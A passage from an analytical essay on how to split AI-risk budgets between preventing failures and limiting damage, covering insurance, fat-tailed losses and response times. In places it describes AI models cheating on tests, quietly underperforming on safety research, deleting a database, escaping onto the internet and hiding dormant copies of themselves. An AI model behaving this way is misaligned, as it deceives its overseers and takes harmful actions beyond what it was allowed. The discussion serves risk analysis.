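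Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that ordinary liability can't control risks this large and proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses. Courts would have to award these for smaller accidents, while the developer could still pay, because the threat of damages it couldn't pay once bankrupt wouldn't make it take more care.

Insurance is useful when a loss makes a person need money more, as a fire does. Other harms are uninsurable because they don't have this effect. Someone who loses a child is far worse off, but a payment won't replace the child, and money may be no more useful to them than before. Cook and Graham's *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* is about irreplaceable goods of this kind. A person might buy no insurance against losing one and still pay a great deal to make the loss less likely.

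Trout argues that insurance could help indirectly even with extinction, because precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the chance of uninsurable ones. This is plausible for good security and monitoring, which work against many kinds of failure, but less plausible for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any that has yet led to an insurance claim.

### Mandatory cover

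Governments can require companies to buy insurance, provide it themselves, or pay for losses above what insurers will cover. Each of these measures can lower the probability of a failure (p), lower the resulting loss (L), or only change who pays.

A mandate would ensure that victims are paid, but it could either lower or raise p for a judgment-proof developer, depending on whether the premium reflects the developer's precautions. If the firm with $22.5 million in assets had to insure the full $90 million and its premium reflected its precautions, it would spend $2 million on prevention and p would fall from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. If the premium didn't reflect its precautions, it would spend nothing and p would rise to 10 percent. The mandate's effect on L likewise depends on whether the insurer rewards containment.

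Trout recommends requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance against named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers would have to cover events they usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. A $2 billion policy would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, or 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk in a joint pool. Either would probably be a monopoly with a strong reason to inspect its few members closely.

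The plan would also bar captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout fears that the largest developers would otherwise use them to avoid outside scrutiny. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because it leaves the loss in the same corporate group. But bearing its own losses gives a developer rich enough to pay them a reason to take care. So the case for barring captives depends more on developers being overconfident or rushed than on the basic theory.

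A regulator could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. Trout notes that economists' models give different answers about which requirement is better. Asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and compulsory insurance may work better when it mainly controls the accident's size.

### Public backstops and the nuclear precedent

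After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by committing the federal government to pay part of any very large loss. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London.

A backstop of this kind mainly changes who pays. It may lower L a little by paying victims quickly and keeping insurers solvent, so that one disaster doesn't cause a wave of bankruptcies. If taxpayers provide it too cheaply, it can raise p. The AIUC report warned that the American terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and cited evidence of moral hazard. Developers may count on a rescue even without a formal scheme if they think the government considers them too important to fail.

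A fund paid for by a flat levy has the same weakness. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout suggests that a government could instead charge developers according to the risk they pose, even for disasters too large for anyone to insure. This charge would be more like a tax on risk than an insurance premium, and it could lower p even if the government never paid a claim. But the government would need to measure the risk that private insurers have struggled to price.

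Supporters of insurance for AI often point to nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the first commercial plants on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Now each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident exceeds that coverage, and the federal government serves as a backstop. CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI. The AIUC report sketches a version in which companies would bear about the first $500 million in losses, and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that.

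The private layer probably lowers p. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers part of the credit. It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to insurers, because government regulators were inspecting the same plants.

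Congress added the shared industry layer in 1975, giving every operator a financial stake in every other operator's safety. But Trout notes that the operators did not form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they also began to pay premiums up front. A bill that arrives only after a disaster may be too distant to change operators' behaviour. The federal layer mostly moves the cost to taxpayers. The Act does lower L slightly, because it makes private insurers part of the emergency plan, with staff ready to pay victims immediately.

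AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that would make the scheme harder to run. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident happens at a single reactor. A faulty model could cause losses in thousands of companies at once, and lawyers could argue for years about whether these were one event or many. The losses might also cross borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) warns that countries differ on whose law applies and how much victims receive, and questions whether public money should underwrite private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. The comparison works best for Trout's narrow mandate, which would cover a few developers that are as easy to identify as power plants.

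### Going without cover

For now, most companies have little or no insurance against a large AI loss when they decide how much to spend on limiting damage. Ehrlich and Yin (2012) argue in *The Problem of the Uninsured* that understanding people who lack health insurance requires considering the other ways they protect themselves, and the same applies to these companies.

Suppose an insurer will cover only the first $4.5 million of the owner's $9 million loss, for a fair premium of $900,000, and adjusts the premium for precautions. The owner would pay up to $1.16 million for backups that halve the loss, compared with $0.90 million under full cover and $2.44 million with no insurance. For retraining that halves the probability of the loss, the owner would pay about $1 million. As cover shrinks, damage limitation becomes steadily more valuable to the owner, while the value of prevention first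 rises and then falls.

A policy limit also removes some of the moral hazard. If a company could lose $200 million and has a $50 million policy with a fixed premium, it bears the last $150 million. Prevention is worth three quarters as much to the company as it would be without the policy, because the insurer gets the rest of the benefit. But the company keeps all the savings from reducing the damage, until the loss falls to $50 million.

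Companies that use another company's model have an especially strong reason to prepare. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, and other developers have similar terms. A customer that pays $50,000 a year for an agent could recover no more than that if the agent destroyed $2 million worth of records. If the customer's own insurer has excluded AI, tested backups may be its only protection against the other $1.95 million in losses.

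A lack of insurance has this effect only when the company would have to bear the loss. The developer with $22.5 million in assets gains nothing by reducing a $90 million disaster to $45 million, because it would go bankrupt either way. A compulsory policy with a discount for good containment would give that developer a reason to limit the damage.

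## How catastrophic losses change the division

A loss can be catastrophic because it is enormous or because it is permanent. Enormous losses tend to favour damage limitation, because a few of them can make up most of the expected loss, and a measure that stops losses from growing that large removes that part. Permanent losses tend to favour prevention, because there may be nothing useful to do afterwards. Loss of control over AI could be enormous, permanent or both, so a planner can't decide where to put the money just from knowing that it would be catastrophic.

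### When a few losses dominate the average

Suppose one kind of AI failure always costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than $l billion is 1/l. Half of these failures cost less than $2 billion, but one in 100 costs more than $100 billion and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 trillion. This is a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a fat tail. In general, the chance that the loss exceeds $l billion is 1/lᵃ, where a is the tail index. The index is 1 in this example, and a lower index would mean a fatter tail.

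The average cost of such a failure is infinite. If we ignore the part of any loss above M billion, the average is

1 + ln M

which grows by 2.3 each time M is multiplied by ten and never settles down. Halving the probability of failure halves an infinite expected loss, and the result is still infinite. Halving the size of every loss doesn't help either. But if containment stops every loss at $1 trillion, M is 1,000 and the average is about $7.9 billion. On this arithmetic, the cap is worth more than any cut in probability short of eliminating the failure.

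But the cap must hold even in the worst cases, which are the ones most likely to break it. If it fails once in 1,000 times regardless of how large the loss would have been, the average loss is infinite again. A physical limit on what a system can reach comes closer to meeting this requirement than an emergency team that usually arrives in time.

Real losses in dollars also have some upper limit, and including it changes the comparison. The table gives the expected loss when the chance of a failure is 10 percent.

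| Tail index | Largest possible loss | With neither measure | With the probability halved | With losses capped at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | Infinite | Infinite | $0.79 billion |
| 1 | $1 quadrillion | $1.48 billion | $0.74 billion | $0.79 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 quadrillion | $200 billion | $100 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 2 | $1 quadrillion | $0.20 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.20 billion |

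The first two rows differ only in what happens beyond $1 quadrillion, yet the cap is infinitely better than halving the probability in the first row and slightly worse in the second. With an index of 0.5, the cap is 16 times as good as halving the probability. With an index of 2, it is almost worthless, because losses above $1 trillion are too rare to matter. A cap is therefore the better choice only if the tail is very fat and the possible losses extend far beyond the cap. To use this result, a planner would have to know the tail index for AI failures, and too few large failures have occurred to estimate it.

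### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a long argument about a similar infinity in climate policy. It began with Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which presents what Weitzman named the dismal theorem. The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, C, is whatever remains after subtracting the damage from climate change. The theorem rests on four premises:

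1. People are risk-averse at every level of consumption, and their relative risk aversion never fades to zero. As C approaches zero, one more unit of consumption becomes immensely valuable.
2. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread. In the climate example, the main unknown is how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.
3. People can learn about the spread only from a finite number of observations, n, and their earlier beliefs don't completely rule out very large values. Weitzman measures the strength of those earlier beliefs by a number k.
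4. Nothing people know in advance puts a firm floor under consumption. The model includes a floor, but it depends on how much society values its own survival, and it falls towards zero as that value rises.

Weitzman derives from these premises how much present consumption society would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. As the floor falls towards zero, this amount rises without limit.

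This happens because people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from data. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of a disaster falls faster than exponentially with its size. When people have to estimate the spread, the bell curve becomes a Student-t curve, which looks almost the same in the middle, but in its tail the probability falls only as a power of the disaster's size. Weitzman measures size on a logarithmic scale of consumption, so the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. This rise eventually outweighs the fall in probability, whatever the power. More data makes the power larger (it is n + k), but no finite amount of data changes the result.

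In the Pareto example, the expected loss was infinite only because the tail index was as low as 1. The dismal theorem holds for any index, because the tail is in the logarithm of consumption. Risk aversion makes the marginal value of consumption rise exponentially as that logarithm falls, which outweighs the thinning of any power-law tail.

Weitzman recommended studying the worst cases of climate change more than the likely ones and looking for ways to "slim down the bad fat tail quickly" in an emergency, rather than spending everything society has on prevention. The main example is geoengineering, such as putting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet if warming starts to run away. This is meant to limit the damage from extreme outcomes, but Weitzman warned that it might not be suitable as a first line of defence.

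The article also lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen disasters that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. Weitzman considered climate change by far the most worrying of them, partly because people know more about some of the others. Astronomers have data on asteroid orbits and past collisions, so n is high. For genetically modified crops, k is high because countless combinations of genes have already undergone natural selection, which is a reason to believe in advance that an escaped gene is unlikely to take over. For AI, both n and k are low, because nobody has observed a large-scale loss of control and no well-established principle limits how much harm such a loss could do.

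### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that most uncertain situations don't meet the theorem's conditions. He stated his objections most clearly in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

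One objection to the first premise, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, is that society should then be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even a chance with a million zeros after the decimal point. No society behaves like this, and it's hard to argue that one should. If zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the infinity disappears.

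Nordhaus also argues that a tail has to be very fat to cause trouble. In a simplified version of the model, the probability density of very low consumption c shrinks like cᵏ, where k now measures how thin the tail is. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if relative risk aversion is at least k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1 percent of the observations. That tail is too thin for the theorem to apply, because with k at about 3, relative risk aversion would have to be at least 4, and Weitzman's own examples use 2.

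This evidence suits climate change better than AI, because a history of national disasters can't include a permanent global disaster. A country whose economy collapses can still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, and every country in the data either survived in some form or had survivors.

The theorem would also fail if the damage had a firm upper limit. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would still be terrible. AI has no comparable historical record from which to estimate a limit.

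For dividing a budget, the most important objection to the dismal theorem is that it doesn't include policies. It describes how bad the future might be, but a planner needs to know what each measure would change. If the worst asteroids would kill everyone whatever people did, they would have no bearing on the choice between two asteroid defences. Nordhaus calls this "tail irrelevance". In the Pareto example, halving the probability of a failure is clearly better than leaving it unchanged, but the expected loss is infinite either way, so the average can't distinguish good measures from bad ones.

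Weitzman (2009) had already replied to the first version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreeing that limiting the losses or the utility function easily removes the infinity. But the answer then depends on the limit, which somebody has to choose without much evidence. The table above has the same weakness. With a tail index of 0.5, the expected loss is $6.2 billion if the largest possible loss is $1 trillion, and $200 billion if the largest possible loss is $1 quadrillion. A planner could defend either figure. Weitzman wanted economists to keep calculating costs and benefits but to be open about how much the results depend on such choices.

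Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than the infinity in Weitzman's theorem suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis, and the 2010 draft includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to tails. Nordhaus is more persuasive about the theorem itself, since people don't act as if any outcome were infinitely bad. But Weitzman's warning about fragile estimates still holds, and it applies more strongly to AI, where there is no physical limit or long record to constrain them. A planner can respond by repeating the calculation for several tails and limits, and by preferring measures that do reasonably well in all of them.

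They also disagreed about waiting. Nordhaus thought that people could correct their course as they learned more about the climate. Weitzman answered that this works only if the damage is reversible, and estimated that about 35 percent of any carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there a century later, and 20 percent after a thousand years. A planner facing an irreversible loss can't hold money back until the danger is clearer, and has to spend it before the loss occurs.

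### When nothing can restore what was lost

The marginal return on damage limitation is −p(x)L′(y). If spending cannot change the size of the loss, L′(y) is zero and so is the return. Every dollar should then go to prevention, however fat the tail is.

A permanent loss also changes what money is worth afterwards. Cook and Graham defined two values for something money can't replace. The ransom is the most its owner would pay to prevent its otherwise certain loss. The compensation is the least that would make the owner as well off after losing it as before. These values can be far apart and usually rise with the owner's wealth, whereas both equal the market price for something with a perfect substitute on sale.

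Suppose a person has $1 million and logarithmic utility, and losing an irreplaceable thing would be as bad for them as losing half of that money. They would pay a ransom of up to $500,000 to avoid the loss. The compensation for the loss would be $1 million, because after it they would need twice as much money to be as happy as before. They would buy no insurance, even at a fair price, because the loss doesn't make an extra dollar more useful to them. But they would pay about $6,900 to lower the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which implies a value of roughly $690,000 for the thing.

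Cook and Graham proved that the right value for this purpose always lies between the ransom and the compensation, provided that the ransom rises with wealth. They also proved that the amount of fair insurance people buy understates this value. In this example, an official who judged the value of protection by how much insurance people buy would put it at zero. Officials could make a similar mistake with AI. Insurers exclude the largest losses for their own reasons, but even if they sold cover against human extinction and nobody bought it, that wouldn't show that people didn't mind the risk.

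In the extreme case, money has no use at all after the loss. The company owner with $10 million, logarithmic utility and a 20 percent chance of a failure refused to pay $900,000 to halve that chance. Suppose the failure is now one after which nobody can use money, and fix the owner's utility in that state at 0. This is as bad as being left with $1 million was before, so the starting point is the same:

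0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × ln 10 = 1.842

After paying for the retraining, the owner has

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × ln 9.1 = 1.987

In the original case, the same purchase lowered expected utility to 1.757. The whole difference of 0.230 comes from the bad state, where the fee used to take most of the owner's remaining money and now takes nothing useful. The most the owner would pay rises from $0.79 million to about $2.26 million. Backups used to be the better purchase, but now they can't help in the bad state, and paying $900,000 for them lowers expected utility to 1.767.

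This result depends on the choice of 0. An owner who considered the loss worse than being left with $1 million would pay more to prevent it.

Tan (2026) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that liability is also useless after an existential disaster, because nobody could enforce it. It can only work by deterring developers in advance.

Not all permanent losses are equally bad, though. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the permanent collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people could remain numerous and prosperous but have no say in the future. Spending that made disempowerment more likely and extinction less likely would reduce the loss without restoring anything. The argument for putting everything into prevention therefore holds strictly only when the planner defines the loss event as one particular outcome,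 such as extinction.

### Separating the recoverable from the irrecoverable

A fat tail can contain losses of both kinds. An AI failure might cost $10 trillion and leave people able to rebuild, or it might cost less at first and leave them unable to regain control. Instead of choosing one argument for the whole tail, a planner can split it:

expected loss = p × [(1 − r) × A + r × V]

Here p is the probability of a serious failure, r is the chance that such a failure causes an irrecoverable loss, A is the average recoverable loss, and V is the value placed on an irrecoverable one.

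As an invented example, let p be 1 percent, r be 10 percent, A be $1 trillion and V be $1,000 trillion. The table compares three measures.

| Measure | Chance of permanent loss | Average recoverable loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | $1 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| Halve the chance of failure | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $0.505 trillion |
| Halve every recoverable loss | 0.10% | $0.5 trillion | $1.005 trillion |
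| Make half the permanent losses recoverable, at $10 trillion each | 0.05% | $1.47 trillion | $0.514 trillion |

Halving the recoverable losses achieves almost nothing, because they are a small part of the total. If the failure is the loss event, the last measure is also damage limitation, but by changing r it does nearly as well as halving the chance of failure. It raises the average recoverable loss by almost half, because that average now includes disasters that would otherwise have been permanent. An evaluator who looked only at this average would think the measure had made matters worse.

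The figure for V is close to a guess. But both of the good measures halve the chance of a permanent loss, and the three measures would rank in the same order for any V far above $10 trillion.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes making irrecoverable losses recoverable by listing the conditions people would need to regain control from any AI system, then using security engineering to make those conditions hold. For example, robots could stop working unless their hardware regularly received authorization from people, a requirement that software couldn't override. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack could disable. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply to a system however capable it is, so people wouldn't have to outsmart it.

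A system that couldn't defeat such controls directly might persuade people to do it, and the paper concedes that persuasion needs separate measures. It also says experts would have to keep the list of conditions up to date, and that it isn't clear which organisation could manage this work. One missing condition might make recovery impossible. The effect on r could therefore be large or close to zero, and nobody has yet tested the idea on systems like those it is meant for.

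Even a successful recovery might not last. A hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when the authorities reconnect the network. The paper's surest remedy is to keep some infrastructure switched off indefinitely or replace it. A planner who moves an outcome from "impossible" to "extremely costly" should therefore account for that extreme cost when estimating A.

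It can also be hard to tell which group a loss belongs to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will. To call a loss irrecoverable, a planner needs a reason why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. Extinction easily meets this test. A collapse of government and industry might last for generations and still be recoverable. Stored knowledge, seeds and tools would then have some value, but a planner who had assumed recovery was impossible would have bought none of them.

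### Why the share of catastrophes survived can mislead

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the share of catastrophes people would survive can fall even as the total risk falls. This share can therefore be a misleading measure of a safety programme, even if resilience matters because it makes catastrophes survivable. Similarly, better testing can make a monitor look worse by removing the failures it would have caught.

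Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10 percent, made up of an 8 percent chance of one that people recover from and a 2 percent chance of one that they don't. People would then recover from 80 percent of catastrophes. Now suppose a new safety programme prevents most of the crude failures but few of the subtle ones. The chance of a recoverable catastrophe falls from 8 percent to 2 percent, and the chance of an irrecoverable one falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

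| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with recovery | 8% | 2% |
| Catastrophe without recovery | 2% | 1.5% |
| Share of catastrophes survived | 80% | 57% |

The programme has made everyone safer by cutting the chance of permanent loss by a quarter. But an official who tracked only the share of failures survived might conclude that resilience had collapsed.

The share of catastrophes that people survive can also mislead in the other direction. If developers became careless because they trusted the recovery plans, the chance of a catastrophe with recovery might rise to 17.6 percent and the chance of one without recovery to 2.4 percent. People would then survive 88 percent of catastrophes, a larger share than before, but face a greater risk of permanent loss. The right comparison is between the total probability of an irrecoverable loss with the recovery plans and without them.

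That total has a part that a conditional survival rate can't show at all. Writing Q for the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once a catastrophe has happened, Sienicki and Sienicki give

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment. Food reserves and emergency shutdowns raise Q but do little about this term, because these cases involve no emergency to respond to. Keeping institutions able to overrule or replace the AI systems they use would address it more directly.

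### Judging several catastrophes together

So far the planner has dealt with one danger at a time, but AI could cause more than one kind of catastrophe, and societies also face pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that when catastrophes are large, it may be best to avert only some of them, even if each is worth averting on its own. The usual approach, which compares the cost and benefit of averting each danger separately and averts every one that passes, can therefore fail.

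In their model, a catastrophe destroys part of society's consumption, and averting it costs a fixed share of consumption for ever. If relative risk aversion is 2 and society would give up a share w to avert one catastrophe, the gain from averting it is

1/(1 − w) − 1

These gains add up across catastrophes, while the costs multiply, because each project takes its share of what the others have left.

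Suppose society would give up half its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes. Averting one brings a gain of 1, and averting both brings a gain of 2, for which society would give up two thirds of its consumption, not all of it. If averting each catastrophe costs 40 percent of consumption, each project passes its own cost-benefit test, since 40 is less than 50. Doing both leaves 60 percent of 60 percent, or 36 percent of consumption. The total cost is therefore 64 percent, just under two thirds, so averting both is better than averting neither.

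But averting only one catastrophe is better still. After paying for the first project, society would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second catastrophe, and that project costs 40 percent. Evaluating the second project alone would miss this. With one danger gone, people can expect a richer future, so they are less willing to give up present consumption to make it richer still.

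The effect matters only when the figures are this large. If society would give up 0.2 percent of consumption to avert each of two catastrophes alone, it would give up 0.399 percent to avert both, almost exactly the sum. Most AI safety projects cost a tiny share of national income, so testing each one separately is good enough. Separate tests would be less reliable for a policy such as a long halt to AI development, which might cost enough to change what else society could afford.

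The interaction can reverse when the loss is extinction. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one danger raises it to 50 percent, a gain of 25 points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 50 points. Removing the second danger is worth more because the first can no longer kill the people this saves. If each danger has a 1 percent chance instead, this effect nearly disappears too.

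Separate tests can also undervalue a measure that works against several dangers. If a food reserve costs $3 billion and reduces expected losses by $1 billion each from AI failures, pandemics, nuclear war and volcanic eruptions, it fails a test for any one danger, even though its total benefit is $4 billion. Some prevention measures also work against several dangers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms, because a hostile AI system might use it to make a pathogen, and adds that such monitoring would also hinder terrorists. Officials in charge of AI safety and counterterrorism budgets might each reject the project if they counted only the benefit in their own area.

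## How well each kind of spending works for AI

To divide a budget, a planner compares the percentage by which another dollar of prevention would reduce the probability of a failure with the percentage by which another dollar of damage limitation would reduce the loss from one. Experiments on AI models now give some figures for prevention, but only for failures common enough to count in a test. The evidence on damage limitation comes from studies of emergency plans, some role-playing exercises and a few real incidents, and it includes hardly any figures.

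### Training against failures that tests can measure

The most detailed figures come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and trained far smaller models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

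For each kind of failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on test questions. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly weakened the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

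The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 percent to 94 percent, it closes 85 percent of the gap to full honesty. Dishonest answers also fall by 85 percent, from 40 percent of answers to 6 percent. The score on a test like this is the share of failures that the training removed, which is close to what a planner needs. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five test scores for each failure, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and did nothing on a third would score zero.

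According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Paying for more agents therefore helps little without several good tests of the same failure, which people still have to choose or build.

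The work was cheap, at about $4 per agent-hour in fees for the underlying model. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960, not counting the chips. An earlier Anthropic study, which did count the cost of training, spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, the same run would cost a little over $5,000. These figures are averages over whole runs, and each additional dollar buys less once the agents have found the easy improvements.

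Chen and colleagues also paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. But the comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how well a method works.

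A further test used models closer to the systems that might cause serious harm. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the result covers only the same ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

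### From common failures to rare ones

Reducing everyday deception lowers the probability of a disaster only to the extent that the same tendency would cause the disaster. Suppose training removes 85 percent of a measured behaviour. If that behaviour accounts for half of the probability of a disaster, the probability falls by 42.5 percent. If it accounts for only a tenth, the probability falls by 8.5 percent. A containment measure at the same price that removed 20 percent of the loss would be a better purchase than the training only in the second case. No experiment has shown which case is closer to the truth.

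More testing of the same kind won't settle this, because a failure that occurs once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 questions. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic acknowledges, among the study's limits, that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists.

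Comparisons between finished models don't show how much spending on prevention reduces failures. Suppose one model cheats on 1 percent of test tasks and another on 50 percent. The gap would show that cheating isn't a fixed property of AI agents, so prevention could reduce it. But it wouldn't show what either developer had spent to prevent cheating, and the models might also differ in size, training data and much else. To estimate how much cheating each dollar prevents, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different safety budgets and compare them. Even then, the developer would learn only about cheating on tasks, which usually does little harm.

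Some prevention money now pays for AI systems that do safety research, and a model could do worse work on safety than on other research without disclosing it. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a set of coding tasks when they are presented as ordinary research, but only 20 percent when they are presented as safety research. A developer who relied on the first figure would overestimate both the model's output on safety research and the return on the money by 50 percent.

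The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues could less easily underperform unnoticed, because the evaluator scored the trained model rather than relying on the agent's account of it. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, read the records of 1,601 attempts. It found cheating in 2.4 percent, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and they excluded those attempts. Scoring protects against underperformance only when a test can settle whether a method works. Bad work is harder to recognise when people have to judge the research themselves, as with methods for supervising systems more capable than they are. The evidence on prevention is therefore weakest for the research that bears most directly on severe failures.

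### The speed test

Money spent on emergency response reduces a loss only if the response arrives before the harm is complete:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so no one could have responded in time to stop it. Railway later added a 48-hour delay before deletions became permanent, which works as well as a faster response because it gives people time to reverse the deletion.

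Few figures exist for how long responses to AI incidents take. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were loose on the internet, unchecked, for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary on US Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

The benefit of cutting four days to two depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of damage at the start, and the damage doubles at a steady rate until it stops growing at $10 billion because nothing is left within the system's reach.

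| Damage doubles every | Loss if the response takes 4 days | Loss if it takes 2 days | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | $12,600 | $11,200 | 11% |
| 12 hours | $2.6 million | $160,000 | 94% |
| 4 hours | $10 billion | $41 million | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |

In the table, the same improvement removes almost all the loss from medium-speed failures, a little of the loss from slow ones and none of the loss from fast ones. To estimate the return on faster response, a planner would therefore need to know how the expected loss divides among the three. If nearly all of it came from failures that double every hour, the planner should spend nothing on cutting response time from four days to two, although cutting it to ten minutes might be worth a great deal.

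A company has to notice a failure, decide what to do and then do it, so the benefit of spending depends on which of these steps it shortens. If noticing takes four days, deciding takes one day and acting takes two hours, an off switch that works instantly would cut the total response time by less than 2 percent.

### Detection and decision

Detection is often the longest step. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Governments rely on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in use than in a test. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can run and modify them privately. The UK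 AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

Once somebody has noticed a failure, officials have to decide whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks don't agree on how to escalate a risk, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, clear escalation procedures with regular exercises, and rapid, flexible containment measures. The study is a useful list of gaps, but it doesn't estimate how much time each improvement would save or how much loss it would prevent, so planners can't use it to decide which gap to fill first.

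RAND also ran exercises in which people played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same two-hour scenario. The players first had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through networks worldwide.

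Players wanted very different, sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Working out the cause therefore adds to decision time as well as detection time. Many players thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Smith and colleagues wrote the week's delay and how far the agents spread into the scenario, so neither is evidence of what would happen in a real attack. The players' confusion about what to do is better evidence, because it came from the players.

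A planner can measure these times fairly cheaply with drills. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends regular exercises that include government and AI companies, and a formal review after each incident. If the organisers recorded how long each step took, they would have some of the numbers that existing studies lack.

### Acting on a shutdown order

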